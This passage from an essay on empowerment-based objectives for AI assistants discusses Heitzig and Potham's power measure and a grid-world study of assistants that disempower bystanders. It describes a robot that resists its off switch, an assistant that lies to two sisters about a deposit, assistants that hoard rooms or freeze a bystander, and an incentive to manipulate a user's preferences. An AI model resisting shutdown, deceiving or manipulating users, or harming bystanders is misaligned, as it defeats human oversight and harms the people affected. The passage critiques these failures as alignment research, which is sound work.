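Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because the robot resists only when this increases human power by their measure. They have a point, since someone who relies on a machine to breathe loses nearly all her options if it stops. But she should be the one to decide whether to take that risk, and counting the button as worth a single bit greatly understates its value if the measure of power might be mistaken. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume that it may one day become corrupted and start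 reducing people's power. This might give it a reason to leave the destroy button working, though they don't work out whether it would. It seems safer to require a working off switch than to let the robot weigh it against other options.

They also admit that the robot might deceive people about each other. Suppose Dana and her sister want to rent a house together, but each will pay her half of the deposit only if she expects the other to pay. Each doubts the other, so they stay in separate rooms. If the assistant falsely tells each sister that the other has paid, both will pay and be able to do more. The measure counts this as an improvement because it depends on what people can achieve, not on whether they based their decisions on the truth. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe others will do and what the robot predicts. That would discourage this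 lie, but not lies about other things, such as whether any hotels in Lisbon still have rooms.

### When helping one person limits another

Suppose a village has three hotel rooms left for the weekend of the wedding. An assistant trained to widen Dana's options could reserve all three for her, leaving none for two other guests. It would do this without aiming to harm them, because its objective doesn't include their options.

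Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often this happens. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, and whenever one of them reached it, a new goal appeared elsewhere. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to help the user reach her current goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although these assistants could see the goal.

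The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They then measured how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to widen the user's options | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
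| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objectives made a clear difference only for the two more capable assistants. An assistant that focused on the user's goal often froze the bystander when he moved near the user, perhaps because his movements interfered with hers. The assistant that widened the user's options had less reason to freeze him, because it assumed he would move at random when it calculated her options.

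These rates don't measure how much empowerment the bystander lost, since Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss, however small. A rate of 27% also means that in 73% of layouts the bystander had at least as much empowerment as with a random assistant. The rates depend on which assistant is used for comparison. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left him there. This counts as disempowering him because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but it wouldn't count if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing.

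Widening the user's options still caused harm that pursuing her goal did not. In another layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that knew where the user was going would help her get there instead. Similarly, an assistant that knew which hotel room Dana wanted would need to reserve only one. Widening one person's options therefore seems likely to do more harm to others when only one person can hold each option. On the grid, clearing a path for the user could also help the bystander.

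One remedy is to count the bystander's options too. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment in 110 layouts where each person had to collect a key before reaching a goal. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. With the new objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more.

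An assistant that maximizes the simple sum of people's options can take options from one person if it gives slightly more to another. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives more protection to whoever has the least, and they expect that their robot will usually split resources equally. But Dana may not want an assistant that gives every stranger at the wedding the same weight as her. The assistant would also need to know what each stranger could do, and Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic with many bystanders.

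### Combining options with a guess about the goal

Dana's assistant usually has some idea of what she wants, and it would be wasteful to ignore it. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to the goals that she seems more likely to have. If $b_g$ is the assistant's current estimate of the chance that her goal is $g$, and $C_g$ is her capability to reach it, her power becomes

$$I=\log_2\sum_g b_g\,C_g^{\zeta}.$$

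The assistant starts by treating all goals as equally likely and updates $b_g$ as it watches her. If it learns quickly and never forgets, it becomes an ordinary goal-inferring assistant. If it never learns, it only widens her options. None of the experiments described here tested this mixture.

Suppose Dana may want to go to Lisbon, the hills or a beach. One ticket takes her to Lisbon for certain and nowhere else. Another gives her an 80% chance of reaching whichever place she wants. With $\zeta=2$, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, the sum is $b_{\text{Lisbon}}$ for the first ticket and 0.64 for the second. The assistant therefore buys the Lisbon ticket once it is more than 64% sure that she wants Lisbon. If it is 70% sure, this is a mistake, because the Lisbon ticket has a 70% chance of taking her where she wants to go and the other ticket has an 80% chance. The mistake again arises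 because the formula gives extra weight to certainty.

Forgetting allows for the chance that Dana's goal has changed. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure about Lisbon in March, and each month without new evidence it moves 10% of the way back towards treating the three goals as equally likely. It still chooses the Lisbon ticket after six months, when it is 66% sure, but switches to the flexible one after seven, when it is 63% sure. The right rate of forgetting depends on how fast Dana's preferences change, which the assistant also had to estimate to choose a fare.

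Heitzig and Potham also suggest keeping the two objectives separate. The assistant would pursue whatever Dana seems to want, but only through actions that don't reduce people's long-term power. This rule strongly protects against a wrong guess about her goal, but read strictly, it could forbid the fixed ticket to the wedding.

The weighted version has a different weakness, which is an incentive to change what Dana wants. An assistant that gives every possible goal the same weight gains nothing by changing which one she has. One that gives more weight to her likely goals gains by making her wants easier to satisfy, as does a recommender trained for long-run engagement. If the assistant can always find her a beach but often fails to find a cottage in the hills, it has a reason to show her more beaches so that she comes to prefer them.
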